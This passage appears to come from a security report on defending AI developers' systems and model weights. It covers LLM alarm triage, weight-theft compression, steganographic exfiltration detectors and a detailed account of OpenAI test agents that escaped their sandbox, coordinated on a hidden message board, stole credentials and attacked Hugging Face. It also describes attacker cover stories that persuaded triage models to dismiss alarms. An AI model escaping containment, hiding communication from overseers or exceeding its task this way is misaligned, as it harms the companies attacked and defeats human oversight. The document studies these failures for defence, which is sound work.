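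Nobody used the credentials that the researchers had planted. This is weak evidence about real thieves, because the credentials weren't anywhere thieves would look. InferD may also undercount skilled attackers. It replies faster than a real model could and can't solve reasoning problems, so a careful visitor can tell that it isn't a real model and leave.

The AI security company Pillar Security recorded many more attacks. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions on the company's decoys between December 2025 and January 2026. It describes criminals who found exposed AI services, checked that they worked and sold access to them, a crime known as LLMjacking. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* gives an average of 972 sessions a day, which implies 36 days of recording. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026)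 gives the same daily average but over 40 days, which would make almost 39,000 sessions. Lee also reports that the criminals took nine minutes to exploit a credential after obtaining it.

Pillar's total isn't comparable with InferD's, because one session can contain many requests and Pillar counted only attacks. Both studies show that an AI service open to the internet attracts attention almost immediately, but neither can show how often a developer's internal network is attacked. An alarm for every stranger who visits an outside decoy would also give the blue team more alarms than it could handle. Decoys inside the network are more useful for catching an intruder than outside ones, which are better for learning what attackers are trying.

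### Language models that sort alarms

Security teams now use language models to read alarms before people do. According to Elastic, this is how Hugging Face first noticed the July 2026 intrusion. The model receives an alarm along with related records, or tools to search for them, and either dismisses the alarm or passes it to an analyst. Passing on a false alarm wastes some of the analyst's time, but dismissing a real attack is more serious because it may never be examined again.

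Three evaluations measured both kinds of error. Canale gave Google's models the combined alarms from his simulation. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded network activity and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 investigate 1,247 alarms. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested several models on smaller sets, including one of 35 alarms.

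| Model | Study | Real attacks dismissed | False alarms passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Canale | 17 of 39 | 2.7 of 32.7 a day |
| Gemini 4 | Canale | 12 of 39 | 3.3 of 32.7 a day |
| GPT-4.1, best of five common methods | Tsegai and colleagues | 91 of 225 | 1 of 1,022 |
| GPT-4.1, redesigned system | Tsegai and colleagues | 7 of 225 | 12 of 1,022 |
| GPT-5 | *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 1 of 5 | 0 of 30 |
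| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 1 of 5 | 3 of 30 |

The models are good at removing false alarms, but most of them dismiss far too many attacks. GPT-5 classified 97 per cent of the 35 alarms correctly but dismissed one of the five attacks. Because the set contained only five attacks, GPT-5's true detection rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 96 per cent. On a larger set from the same study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognised every attack.

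Tsegai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 often dismissed attack alarms because its searches returned nothing. With a method called ReAct, in which the model chooses each search after seeing the last result, it dismissed 98.6 per cent of attack alarms when its searches found no records and 30.3 per cent when they found some. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. Asking the model to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. In one method, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

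Their redesigned system, AIDA, divides the work among three agents. The first gathers evidence and commits to a proposed decision. The second, which can't see the first one's private reasoning, looks for evidence against the decision or gaps in it. The third decides or asks for another round of searching, and it requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alarm than to pass it on.

AIDA missed only 3.1 per cent of the attack alarms, but the test was fairly easy in two ways. Of the 225 attack alarms, 220 came from website scans and only two from privilege escalation. Attacks also made up 18 per cent of all alarms, far more than in most companies. If AIDA kept the same error rates where one alarm in 1,000 was real, only about 8 per cent of the alarms it passed on would be real. Analysts would still have almost 99 per cent fewer alarms to read.

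Canale reduced the danger by limiting what the model may decide. In his final design, fixed rules send the most suspicious alarms straight to analysts, and the model can close the others only when it is very confident. In three simulations, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached the analysts regardless of what the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, and it cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But it missed four attacks in three later simulations, so the first result was partly luck.

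Training a model to sort alarms can make it miss more attacks. Canale used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on a small model that he had first trained on labelled examples. Across six runs, the model then wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent of alarms from unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36 per cent. The reward may explain this. The model gained 1 point for closing a false alarm and lost 1 for closing an attack, while it gained half a point for passing on an attack and nothing for passing on a false alarm. If an alarm has a probability p of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2p points on average and passing it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 0.4, even though a sensible team would investigate an alarm with a 39 per cent chance of being real.

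A developer may struggle to measure such errors in its own alarms, because it doesn't know which attacks it missed. Lee used synthetic data to test a detector for abusive users of an AI service. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.993 against the true answers but 0.313 against the incomplete and partly wrong records that a real team would have. The low score was mostly due to flaws in the records. Logs from penetration tests can supply better records.

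### When the attacker writes part of the evidence

A model that sorts alarms has to read text that the intruder wrote, such as file names, commands and the reasons given for a request. The intruder can therefore try to word this text so that the model dismisses the alarm, which isn't possible with a simple numerical rule.

In Canale's tests, simply telling the model to treat an event as harmless seldom worked. Such instructions caused flash-lite to close one extra case and Gemini 4 to close none. Plausible lies written by a second model worked much better. It claimed, for instance, that an activity was authorised maintenance, and tried again whenever the alarm stayed open.

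Flash-lite dismissed 19 of the 46 attacks in this test without any persuasion. With the cover stories, it dismissed 22 per cent of the other 27 at the first attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 dismissed 17 per cent after one attempt, and three more attempts didn't raise that figure. Canale had told both models to treat every field as untrusted data, but that instruction doesn't help much against a false statement that looks like ordinary data.

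His limits on the model's authority reduced the figures to 30 per cent for flash-lite and 8 per cent for Gemini 4. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks from the complete design and failed each time. Gemini 4 closed an alarm in two of those cases, but each attack had also raised another alarm that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attempts are too few to show that the design is safe, and a real attacker might know more about the design.

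The attacker in these tests also learned after every attempt whether the alarm had been closed. A developer can make this harder to learn by not reacting visibly to each alarm. The developer can also have the SIEM check the intruder's claims against records the intruder can't edit. If a command is labeled as part of an approved repair, the repair should appear in the maintenance schedule, and the engineer named there can confirm it by phone.

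## Limiting the damage once an attacker is inside

Even when an alarm reaches the right engineer, the intruder has already had some time on the network. Developers should therefore plan for a break-in through a previously unknown flaw. The useful defences at that point limit what the intruder can reach, how long stolen access lasts and how much data can leave. They work even if nobody knows which flaw the intruder used.

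### Virtual machines and network segments

An intruder who controls one container in a test sandbox may be able to use a flaw in the shared operating system to get into every other container on the machine. If each job has its own virtual machine, the same flaw gives the intruder control of only the virtual machine they are already in. To go further, they have to break the hypervisor, the program that shares the hardware among virtual machines. It usually has far fewer functions to attack than a full operating system. The developer can also delete the virtual machine after each job, along with anything the intruder installed there.

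Hypervisors have flaws too, and a researcher at Pwn2Own used one to break out of VMware's ESXi. An intruder may not need a hypervisor flaw, because the virtual machine has to receive its task, fetch packages and return results, and the programs at the other end of those connections can also have flaws. A wrong setting can also undo the isolation, which is how Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed.

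Network segmentation limits what a compromised machine can contact. The developer divides the network into parts and lists the connections allowed between them, so that a sandbox might reach the package mirror but not the weight store. This stops much lateral movement, since an intruder can't use even a valid password on a system they can't reach. They can still attack over a permitted connection.

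The separation between segments also weakens over time. An engineer opens a connection for an urgent job and forgets to close it, or a new monitoring program needs access to every segment. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work the company still had to do.

### Permissions, credentials and a second person

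Least privilege means giving each person or program only the rights its work requires. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes what can happen without it on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running models. An attacker uploads a poisoned model to a public repository, and a company unknowingly runs it. The model could then copy the company's other models and adapters. The company could prevent this copying by giving each running model an identity that can read only that model's files.

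Least privilege can't protect the weights from a program that needs them. An inference server has to read the weights it serves, so an intruder who takes over that server gets them too.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the invented penetration test, the testers found a credential in the log of a failed job. It would have been useless to them if it had expired when the job ended. But an expiry time of an hour won't stop an automated thief, since criminals in the LLMjacking campaign took nine minutes to exploit a credential. An intruder who still controls the machine can also request a new credential whenever the old one expires.

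A developer can require a second person's approval for access to the most sensitive files. At Anthropic, an employee who wants access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from someone else at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A dishonest employee, or an intruder with one stolen account, can't complete this process alone.

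Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights doesn't stop two dishonest employees working together, or one who deceives a busy colleague into approving a request. It also doesn't protect copies kept elsewhere, and the testers in the invented test reached the decoy through one of these. Automated services normally read weights without human approval, since a person can't approve every restart of an inference server.

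A rule requiring a second approval can apply to AI agents as well as employees. In February 2026, Anthropic said it didn't expect to give Claude Opus 4.6 higher security permissions than a single insider has, unless it added further safeguards. An agent with an employee's permissions would then need a second approval too, and the approver could not be another copy of the same model.

### Encrypted computing on GPUs

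Encryption commonly protects weights in storage and on the network, but a program has to decrypt them before it can use them. An administrator of the host machine might then read them from memory. Confidential computing uses features of the processor and GPU to keep the host's operating system and administrators out of that memory. The hardware also encrypts data passing between the processor and the GPU.

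Before the weights arrive on a machine, its hardware signs a report of which software has started. A separate key service releases the decryption key only if the report matches a list of approved software. An attacker who copies the encrypted weights, or starts an altered program on the same machine, doesn't get the key.

This matters most to developers who rent their machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post critical of Anthropic, argues that a developer's weights are only as secure as its compute provider. It concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't keep its promise to resist corporate spies at the companies that host its models. The general point holds if the host can read the weights. The conclusion about Anthropic is harder to judge from outside, because it depends on how well those companies restrain their staff.

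Confidential computing offers much less protection against an intruder who exploits the approved program, because that program holds the decrypted weights and whoever controls it can read them. The signed report shows which program started, but not whether it has a zero-day vulnerability. Hardware flaws can also expose the weights, as can signals such as timing or power use. The key service needs strong protection too, since whoever controls it can approve any program.

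### Why several defences can fail at once

Suppose an intruder in a sandbox has to get through three defences to reach the finished weights: the virtual machine, the network segment's boundary and the approval system. If each fails with probability 0.1, and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Now suppose all three trust the same login service. An intruder who takes it over can change the virtual machine's settings, open the segment boundary and approve their own request. If the chance of that is 0.05, the total chance of reaching the weights is

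0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.05095, or about 5.1 per cent.

That is 51 times the figure without the shared service. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several defences that looked separate. With n layers that each fail with probability p and a shared service that fails with probability s, the total risk is s + (1 − s)pⁿ. Adding layers can't bring it below s. A fourth layer in the example would reduce the risk only from 5.1 to 5.01 per cent, while halving the login service's chance of failure would reduce it to 2.6 per cent.

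The package mirror through which OpenAI's agents left their sandbox in July 2026 was a shared service of this kind. Other possible examples are the cloud account that owns every machine, the tool that installs updates, and a monitoring program with administrator rights everywhere. A flaw in an operating system can have the same effect if every layer runs on that system.

Layers can fail together even without a shared service, because an attacker skilled enough to break one has a better chance against the next. Imagine that nine attackers in ten have a 5 per cent chance against each layer and the tenth has a 55 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent per layer. But the chance that a randomly chosen attacker breaks all three is

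0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 1.7 per cent,

which is 17 times the 0.1 per cent that the simple calculation gives. Almost all of the risk comes from the skilled tenth.

A developer can look for common causes by listing what each layer depends on and checking which items appear on more than one list. The weight store could then have its own login service and administrators. Using software from different makers for different layers would help against a zero-day in one product, but the developer would have more products to patch and configure. None of the probabilities above can be measured accurately, so the list of shared dependencies is probably more useful than the final percentage.

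### How long it takes to copy a model

An intruder who gets past all of these defences still has to move a very large file. Copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 9.3 days at 10 megabits a second.

The theft fails if the time to detect it plus the time to contain it is shorter than the transfer. If a blue team needs three days to notice a transfer and half a day to cut off every route, the developer has to keep the total outgoing rate below

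8 trillion bits / 302,400 seconds ≈ 26 megabits a second.

Detection may take much longer than containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. Their access lasted several weeks, until an outsider alerted Anthropic in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the breach within 90 minutes. The contractors took no weights, but an intruder could have copied a one-terabyte file in those weeks, even at 10 megabits a second.

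Compression gives the defender less time. Developers already shrink models to run them more cheaply, but a model in use has to answer quickly, which limits how far they can shrink it. A thief can accept a copy that needs repair before it works. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much they could compress Qwen2-1.5B, a small public model. They replaced groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, then repeated the process on the remaining errors, which left 1.15 bits per weight. They then trained the damaged model on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original.

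The repaired model lost only 1.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A model with random weights that received the same training did no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file. Brown and colleagues call this 16-fold compression, but going from the usual 16 bits to 1.15 is closer to 14-fold, which is the figure used in the following table.

| Total outgoing rate | 1 TB uncompressed | After 14-fold compression |
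|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 57 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 16 hours |

In the hypothetical penetration test, the blue team cut the connection after three hours, when the attacker had copied 108 gigabytes, or 11 per cent of the decoy file. But a thief might have compressed a real model of that size to about 71 gigabytes, and would then have finished copying it an hour before the cut-off. The decoy consisted of random numbers, which don't compress, so a developer should judge such a test by the compressed size of the real weights.

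It isn't clear whether a leading model would compress as well as Qwen2-1.5B. Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a much larger model, might compress 160-fold. They based this estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not report repairing and testing that model. A developer might plan for 14-fold compression and treat the 160-fold estimate as a warning that much more may be possible.

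A limit on outbound data has to cover the developer's total traffic, including traffic through backups, partner companies and employees' laptops. If each of 100 servers is allowed to send 10 megabits a second, an intruder who controls them all can send a gigabit a second, and each server could send a different piece of the model. The limit also has to be enforced by equipment that an intruder on the servers can't reconfigure.

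### Anthropic's egress limits

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued that the size of a model's weights could help prevent their theft as well as make it easier to spot. If a developer capped the total data leaving its inference servers at less than the size of the weights, a thief couldn't get them out over the network, even with complete control of those servers. The cap would be fairly simple to enforce, but Redwood Research was unsure whether a developer could set it that low without disrupting its customers. With a higher cap, a thief would still need a substantial share of the outgoing capacity.

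In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, as part of the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It described most of its other controls as established practice but called these more experimental. It said that setting the limits had forced it to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect intruders. Its security systems can also block unusual traffic.

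The limits were not yet as strict as Anthropic wanted. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make stealing weights before detection very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no outside connection. The 2025 report gives no figure for the limit, so readers can't work out how long a theft would take.

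The ASL-3 standard also excludes some of the attackers most likely to use a zero-day: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten other groups with state-level resources that could build new attacks from unknown flaws. The limits may still slow such attackers, but Anthropic didn't claim they would stop them.

Anthropic's later claims have also been cautious. Its February 2026 risk report describes direct access to weights as protected from "some forms of insider risk". Keri Warr of Anthropic has co-written two studies of a harder problem, detecting weights hidden inside the model's ordinary answers.

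### Checking answers for hidden weights

An intruder who controls an inference server can use steganography, which means hiding data in innocent-looking material, to smuggle data out in the model's answers. The intruder slightly changes the model's choice of words to encode the data, and accomplices with ordinary accounts collect the answers. The developer can't block those answers without cutting off paying customers. A cap on total traffic wouldn't be enough either, because a busy service may send out as much text in a day as its model takes up on disk.

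Brown and colleagues estimate the number of days such a theft would take as

T = M × c / (E × N × s),

where M is the model's size, c the fraction left after compression, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls and s the share of that data that can carry a hidden message. With a one-terabyte model, no compression, 10,000 accounts that each receive 5 megabytes a day and a tenth of the data usable, the theft would take 200 days. A service that also sends images, speech or video would give the thief more room.

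If the blue team has a fixed probability p of detecting the theft on any day, a thief who needs T days finishes undetected with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. With p = 0.02 and T = 200, that is under 2 per cent. Compressing the model 14-fold cuts the theft to about 14 days and raises the thief's chance to 75 per cent. However, p may not be fixed, because a thief who sends less each day may be harder to notice.

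Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking a model's answers for hidden messages. A model picks each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the question, the answer and the seed, a trusted server can run the same model again and should pick almost exactly the same tokens. If the answer contains a hidden message, some of its tokens will differ from the ones the server picks.

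Honest servers' outputs also differ slightly, because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one is chosen. In the researchers' tests, about 2 per cent of tokens could change in this way. The checking server therefore estimates how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token, and flags the unlikely ones. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide the message within normal variation.

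Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the model can process a finished answer in one pass instead of generating it token by token. The developer also needs to check only a random sample. A service that sends a terabyte of text a day, at 2 kilobytes an answer, sends 500 million answers. If 1 per cent of them carried hidden data, a random check of one answer in 1,000 would still include about 5,000 of the bad ones each day.

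Rinberg and colleagues calculated that, on the public model Qwen3-30B-A3B, their method would leave a thief less than 0.5 per cent of the original capacity to send data out, slowing the theft at least 200-fold. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, and the developer might have replaced the model by that time. But a thief who could compress the weights 14-fold would need only about two weeks, so the slowdown alone doesn't make the theft pointless.

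The 200-fold figure holds only if the intruder doesn't control the checking server and can't alter the records or predict which answers the server will check. It also assumes the intruder has no other way to get data out, such as timing signals or physical theft. The method detects hidden data but doesn't stop it from leaving, unless the developer holds back answers until they pass the check.

Rinberg and colleagues left each developer to decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm, which proved difficult. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method would class as dangerous. This rule falsely raised an alarm on at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers and completely missed one type of attack.

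Their alternative adds up evidence over many answers. A score starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. If one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If half of the answers are suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about 13 answers.

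The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. If the score's average multiplier is at most 1, it has no more than a 0.5 per cent chance of getting that high, however long the monitor runs. The researchers allow another 0.5 per cent for the chance that they set q too low, which limits the total risk of a false alarm to 1 per cent. The guarantee no longer holds if customers start asking very different questions or the developer changes its server software, so the developer would then have to measure q again.

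The full method combines seven such scores. On four public models, it caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who knew the seed could imitate honest errors more closely, and results against them varied by model. It caught all who hid 0.026 bits per token on Qwen3-32B, but none within 250 answers on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030 bits per token.

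At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take more than 260 trillion tokens, which is far too slow even after 14-fold compression. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, or perhaps 20 to 30 long answers.

Brown and colleagues also considered changing the weights themselves. A developer could make them harder to compress, or keep altering them so that a thief has no fixed set to copy. They preferred a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps show where a stolen copy came from. They found it cheap and fairly hard to remove, but it helps only after the theft.

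### What limits on outgoing data leave open

An insider may be able to steal model weights without using the network. Brown and colleagues exclude anyone who can copy weights to a USB drive, and Rinberg and colleagues exclude theft of the hardware. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers insiders who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not those who have access or can request it. The excluded employees are the ones best placed to take a copy. Two-person approval, locked server rooms and searches for removable drives protect against them better than a bandwidth limit does.

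Limits on outgoing bandwidth do little to protect research ideas, because the ideas take so little text to describe. A page describing a new training method is about 2 kilobytes, which an attacker could send out in under 2 milliseconds at 10 megabits a second. A developer can restrict who learns each method, but colleagues who can't discuss their work will make slower progress.

Limits on outgoing data don't prevent distillation, because the imitator needs only the model's ordinary answers. Output verification doesn't help because the answers are genuine and all pass the check. Brown and colleagues note that such imitations usually perform much worse than the original, though one earlier attack recovered the exact final layer of a model through its public interface. Developers can limit each account's queries and look for groups of accounts that send similar questions, but neither measure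 can reliably distinguish a careful imitator from a large customer.

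## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of agents carrying out an unauthorised attack. Both companies later published detailed timelines that show which alarms went off and how people responded.

### Impossible tasks and a shared mirror

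The agents were taking the ExploitGym hacking test, with OpenAI's filters against dangerous hacking switched off. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The two models taking part were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the attacking.

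Some of the test's 898 tasks may be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents given one of these unsolved tasks kept going and looked for other ways to pass. They could reach very little from their sandboxes except Artifactory, the package mirror.

OpenAI had given many jobs the same credential for the mirror, and in May, during training, agents began using it to leave notes for one another. On 26 May agents also reached the internet by exploiting a server-side request forgery flaw in the mirror. An OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time. OpenAI's report doesn't mention any response, and in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents still didn't know about the notes.

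### 27 June: an alarm that didn't stop the test

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited a previously unknown flaw that gave administrator rights to their ordinary credential for the mirror. They created accounts for themselves and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the mirror.

The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many of the numbered entry points on a network to see which ones respond. Within a day or so, responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

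OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. The agents were supposed to attack the test's target programs, not the mirror, which was a service that other research depended on. A port sweep is easy to dismiss during a hacking test because hacking is expected, so an attack on anything outside the exercise would have been a better reason to stop than hacking alone.

Pausing a test is also cheap compared with a break-in. If a day's pause costs $50,000 and an escape would cost $20 million, pausing is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 0.25 per cent chance of preventing an escape. These figures are invented, but the real threshold was probably low too.

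### 5 to 7 July: a new server and a resumed test

The agents used the mirror so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that no employee had created, along with unauthorised add-ons. They took the server offline, kept its storage as evidence and cancelled the agents' credentials.

A rebuilt mirror was running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the flawed part of the mirror and limited the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory. It resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

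An agent reached a public website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online. OpenAI attributes the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack to a separate unknown flaw in Artifactory. Agents also used a different feature of the mirror to create a new message board that day.

OpenAI had repaired the server but not changed the agents. It had trained the research model during the weeks when the earlier message board and internet route were available. It later found that the model's attempts to probe its surroundings had become more common during part of that training, because some had helped it pass its tasks and so earned rewards. An agent with an impossible task was therefore likely to try the mirror again.

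The evidence was much stronger on 5 July than on 27 June. Responders knew that somebody had taken full control of a shared server, yet they let the same intruder near the rebuilt machine after two days. They would probably have waited longer if they had suspected a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### A weekend at Hugging Face

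The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about their test. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a file disclosure flaw. The attack relied on a weakness described earlier, that AI platforms' servers automatically open files from strangers. At 04:38 UTC a Hugging Face server processed the dataset and returned internal settings, including credentials. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the company's timeline, explains that Hugging Face had restricted which web addresses a dataset could use, but not which files on the company's own servers. At 16:07 agents exploited a second flaw, a template injection, to run their own code.

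After that, the agents relied mainly on valid credentials. The most useful belonged to a shared account that had full administrator rights in several clusters because of a setup mistake. The agents also found a key for signing identity tokens, which let them create their own valid credentials, and a key to the company's private network. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one part of the system, they had administrator access in several clusters. In all, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.

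The agents did less damage than that access allowed. According to noze, Hugging Face confirmed access to five datasets with solutions to hacking tests, and its network records ruled out bulk copying of the database behind its dataset service. The agents proposed a change to the company's private code, but nobody accepted it. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that whenever an agent sent the cloud provider a destructive request, it asked only for a simulation. A malicious intruder could have used the same access to delete data or try to tamper with the company's software.

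Several of Hugging Face's security tools recorded signs of the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says a language model that sorts alarms helped connect these signs and reveal the break-in. But the system didn't raise the severity of the resulting alarm, and TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says the alarm never reached the staff on call. noze gives a slightly different account, in which the signs were never connected during the attack. SANS, which trains security professionals, adds that each early probe was too minor to trigger an escalation on its own.

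The security team cut the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. In November, co-founder Thomas Wolf said the team had first noticed many simultaneous attempts, some of them clumsy, in a pattern that didn't look human (ETN, *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*).

Hugging Face has changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages somebody within minutes on any day of the week. This fixes a failure in which the alarm apparently didn't reach anyone who could act on it in time. OpenAI had a different failure, in which people investigated the alarm and left the test running.

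### 19 and 20 July: finding the source

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It described a system that seemed to be built for security research and that worked through many short-lived sandboxes. OpenAI had recently found its own agents attacking its mirror during security research, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

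At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about unusual activity by machine identities belonging to the mirror. The worst damage to OpenAI's own research network came after this alarm. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for security tools. At 15:59 they gained full control of a machine by exploiting an operating system flaw that already had a public CVE number. They then became administrators of a cluster. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alarm.

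Some of these agents had help from the earlier intrusion. On 13 July other agents had stolen the key that the mirror used to sign administrator credentials and left it in a part of the mirror that anyone on the network could read. An agent running a different model found the key six days later and made itself an administrator again.

On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them after the break-in, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced the incident the next day.

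### The two dwell times

Dwell time depends on which events one chooses as the start and end. The most useful choices here are these, with all times in UTC:

| Systems | Start | End | Dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38: a server first returns internal data | 13 July, 14:14: last recovered action, after the team cut access | 57.6 hours (2.4 days) |
| OpenAI's research network, after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06: an agent reaches the internet | 20 July, 00:55: responders delete an administrator account that an agent had created | 12.0 days |
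| OpenAI's research network, from the June intrusion | 26 June, 20:15: agents obtain an administrator credential | 20 July, 00:55 | 23.2 days |

Some accounts say the Hugging Face attack lasted four and a half days, counting from the first recovered action at 02:28 on 9 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* distinguishes that action from the agents' entry into Hugging Face's production systems two days later. In between, the agents were using a machine outside both OpenAI and Hugging Face.

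The 23.2 days for OpenAI include a gap while the mirror was offline or newly rebuilt. Excluding that gap, the agents had unauthorised access for about 21 days. The end point favours OpenAI, because the company did not report shutting down all jobs that used the research model's family until 23 July, and it found one more version running on 29 July.

The agents' stay at Hugging Face was shorter, but they still became administrators of several clusters. At OpenAI, nearly all of the 23-day dwell time came after the alarm on 27 June, so faster detection would have shortened it very little.

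### Evidence that hosted models refused to read

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, usually rounded to 17,600, and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. Nearly 44 per cent took place on 11 July. The company said it reconstructed the actions from logs on a sandbox the agents had used (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). The total therefore includes actions from before the agents entered Hugging Face. According to Fortune, most of the actions failed.

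People could eventually have read all 17,600 log entries, but the agents had encoded much of what they sent. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. This was urgent because a company that doesn't know which credentials were stolen can only cancel them by replacing every credential it has. SANS says the logs also contained the agents' own commentary and pieces of test code that looked like malware.

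Hugging Face first gave the evidence to leading models through their makers' commercial services. noze names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable. Investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the services' safety filters blocked the requests. The attacking agents had worked without such filters, so the restrictions hindered only the defenders.

The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped investigators decode the data, rebuild the timeline and distinguish real damage from false trails. Hugging Face estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the evidence, including the credentials in it, inside the company.

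The filters were partly justified, because an attacker can pretend to be an investigator, and a request to explain an exploit may look the same from either. Hugging Face says its experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A provider could approve known defenders in advance, but SANS argues that an approved exception is no substitute for a tested backup model.

Hugging Face advises other companies to choose such a model before they need it. They should test it on the records of a past attack to see whether it refuses and whether its answers are right. They should also keep it on a separate network, or an intruder may be able to read the investigation or switch the model off.

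### METR and Redwood's review

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board.

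They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had taken part in the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task, while at least one declined to join.

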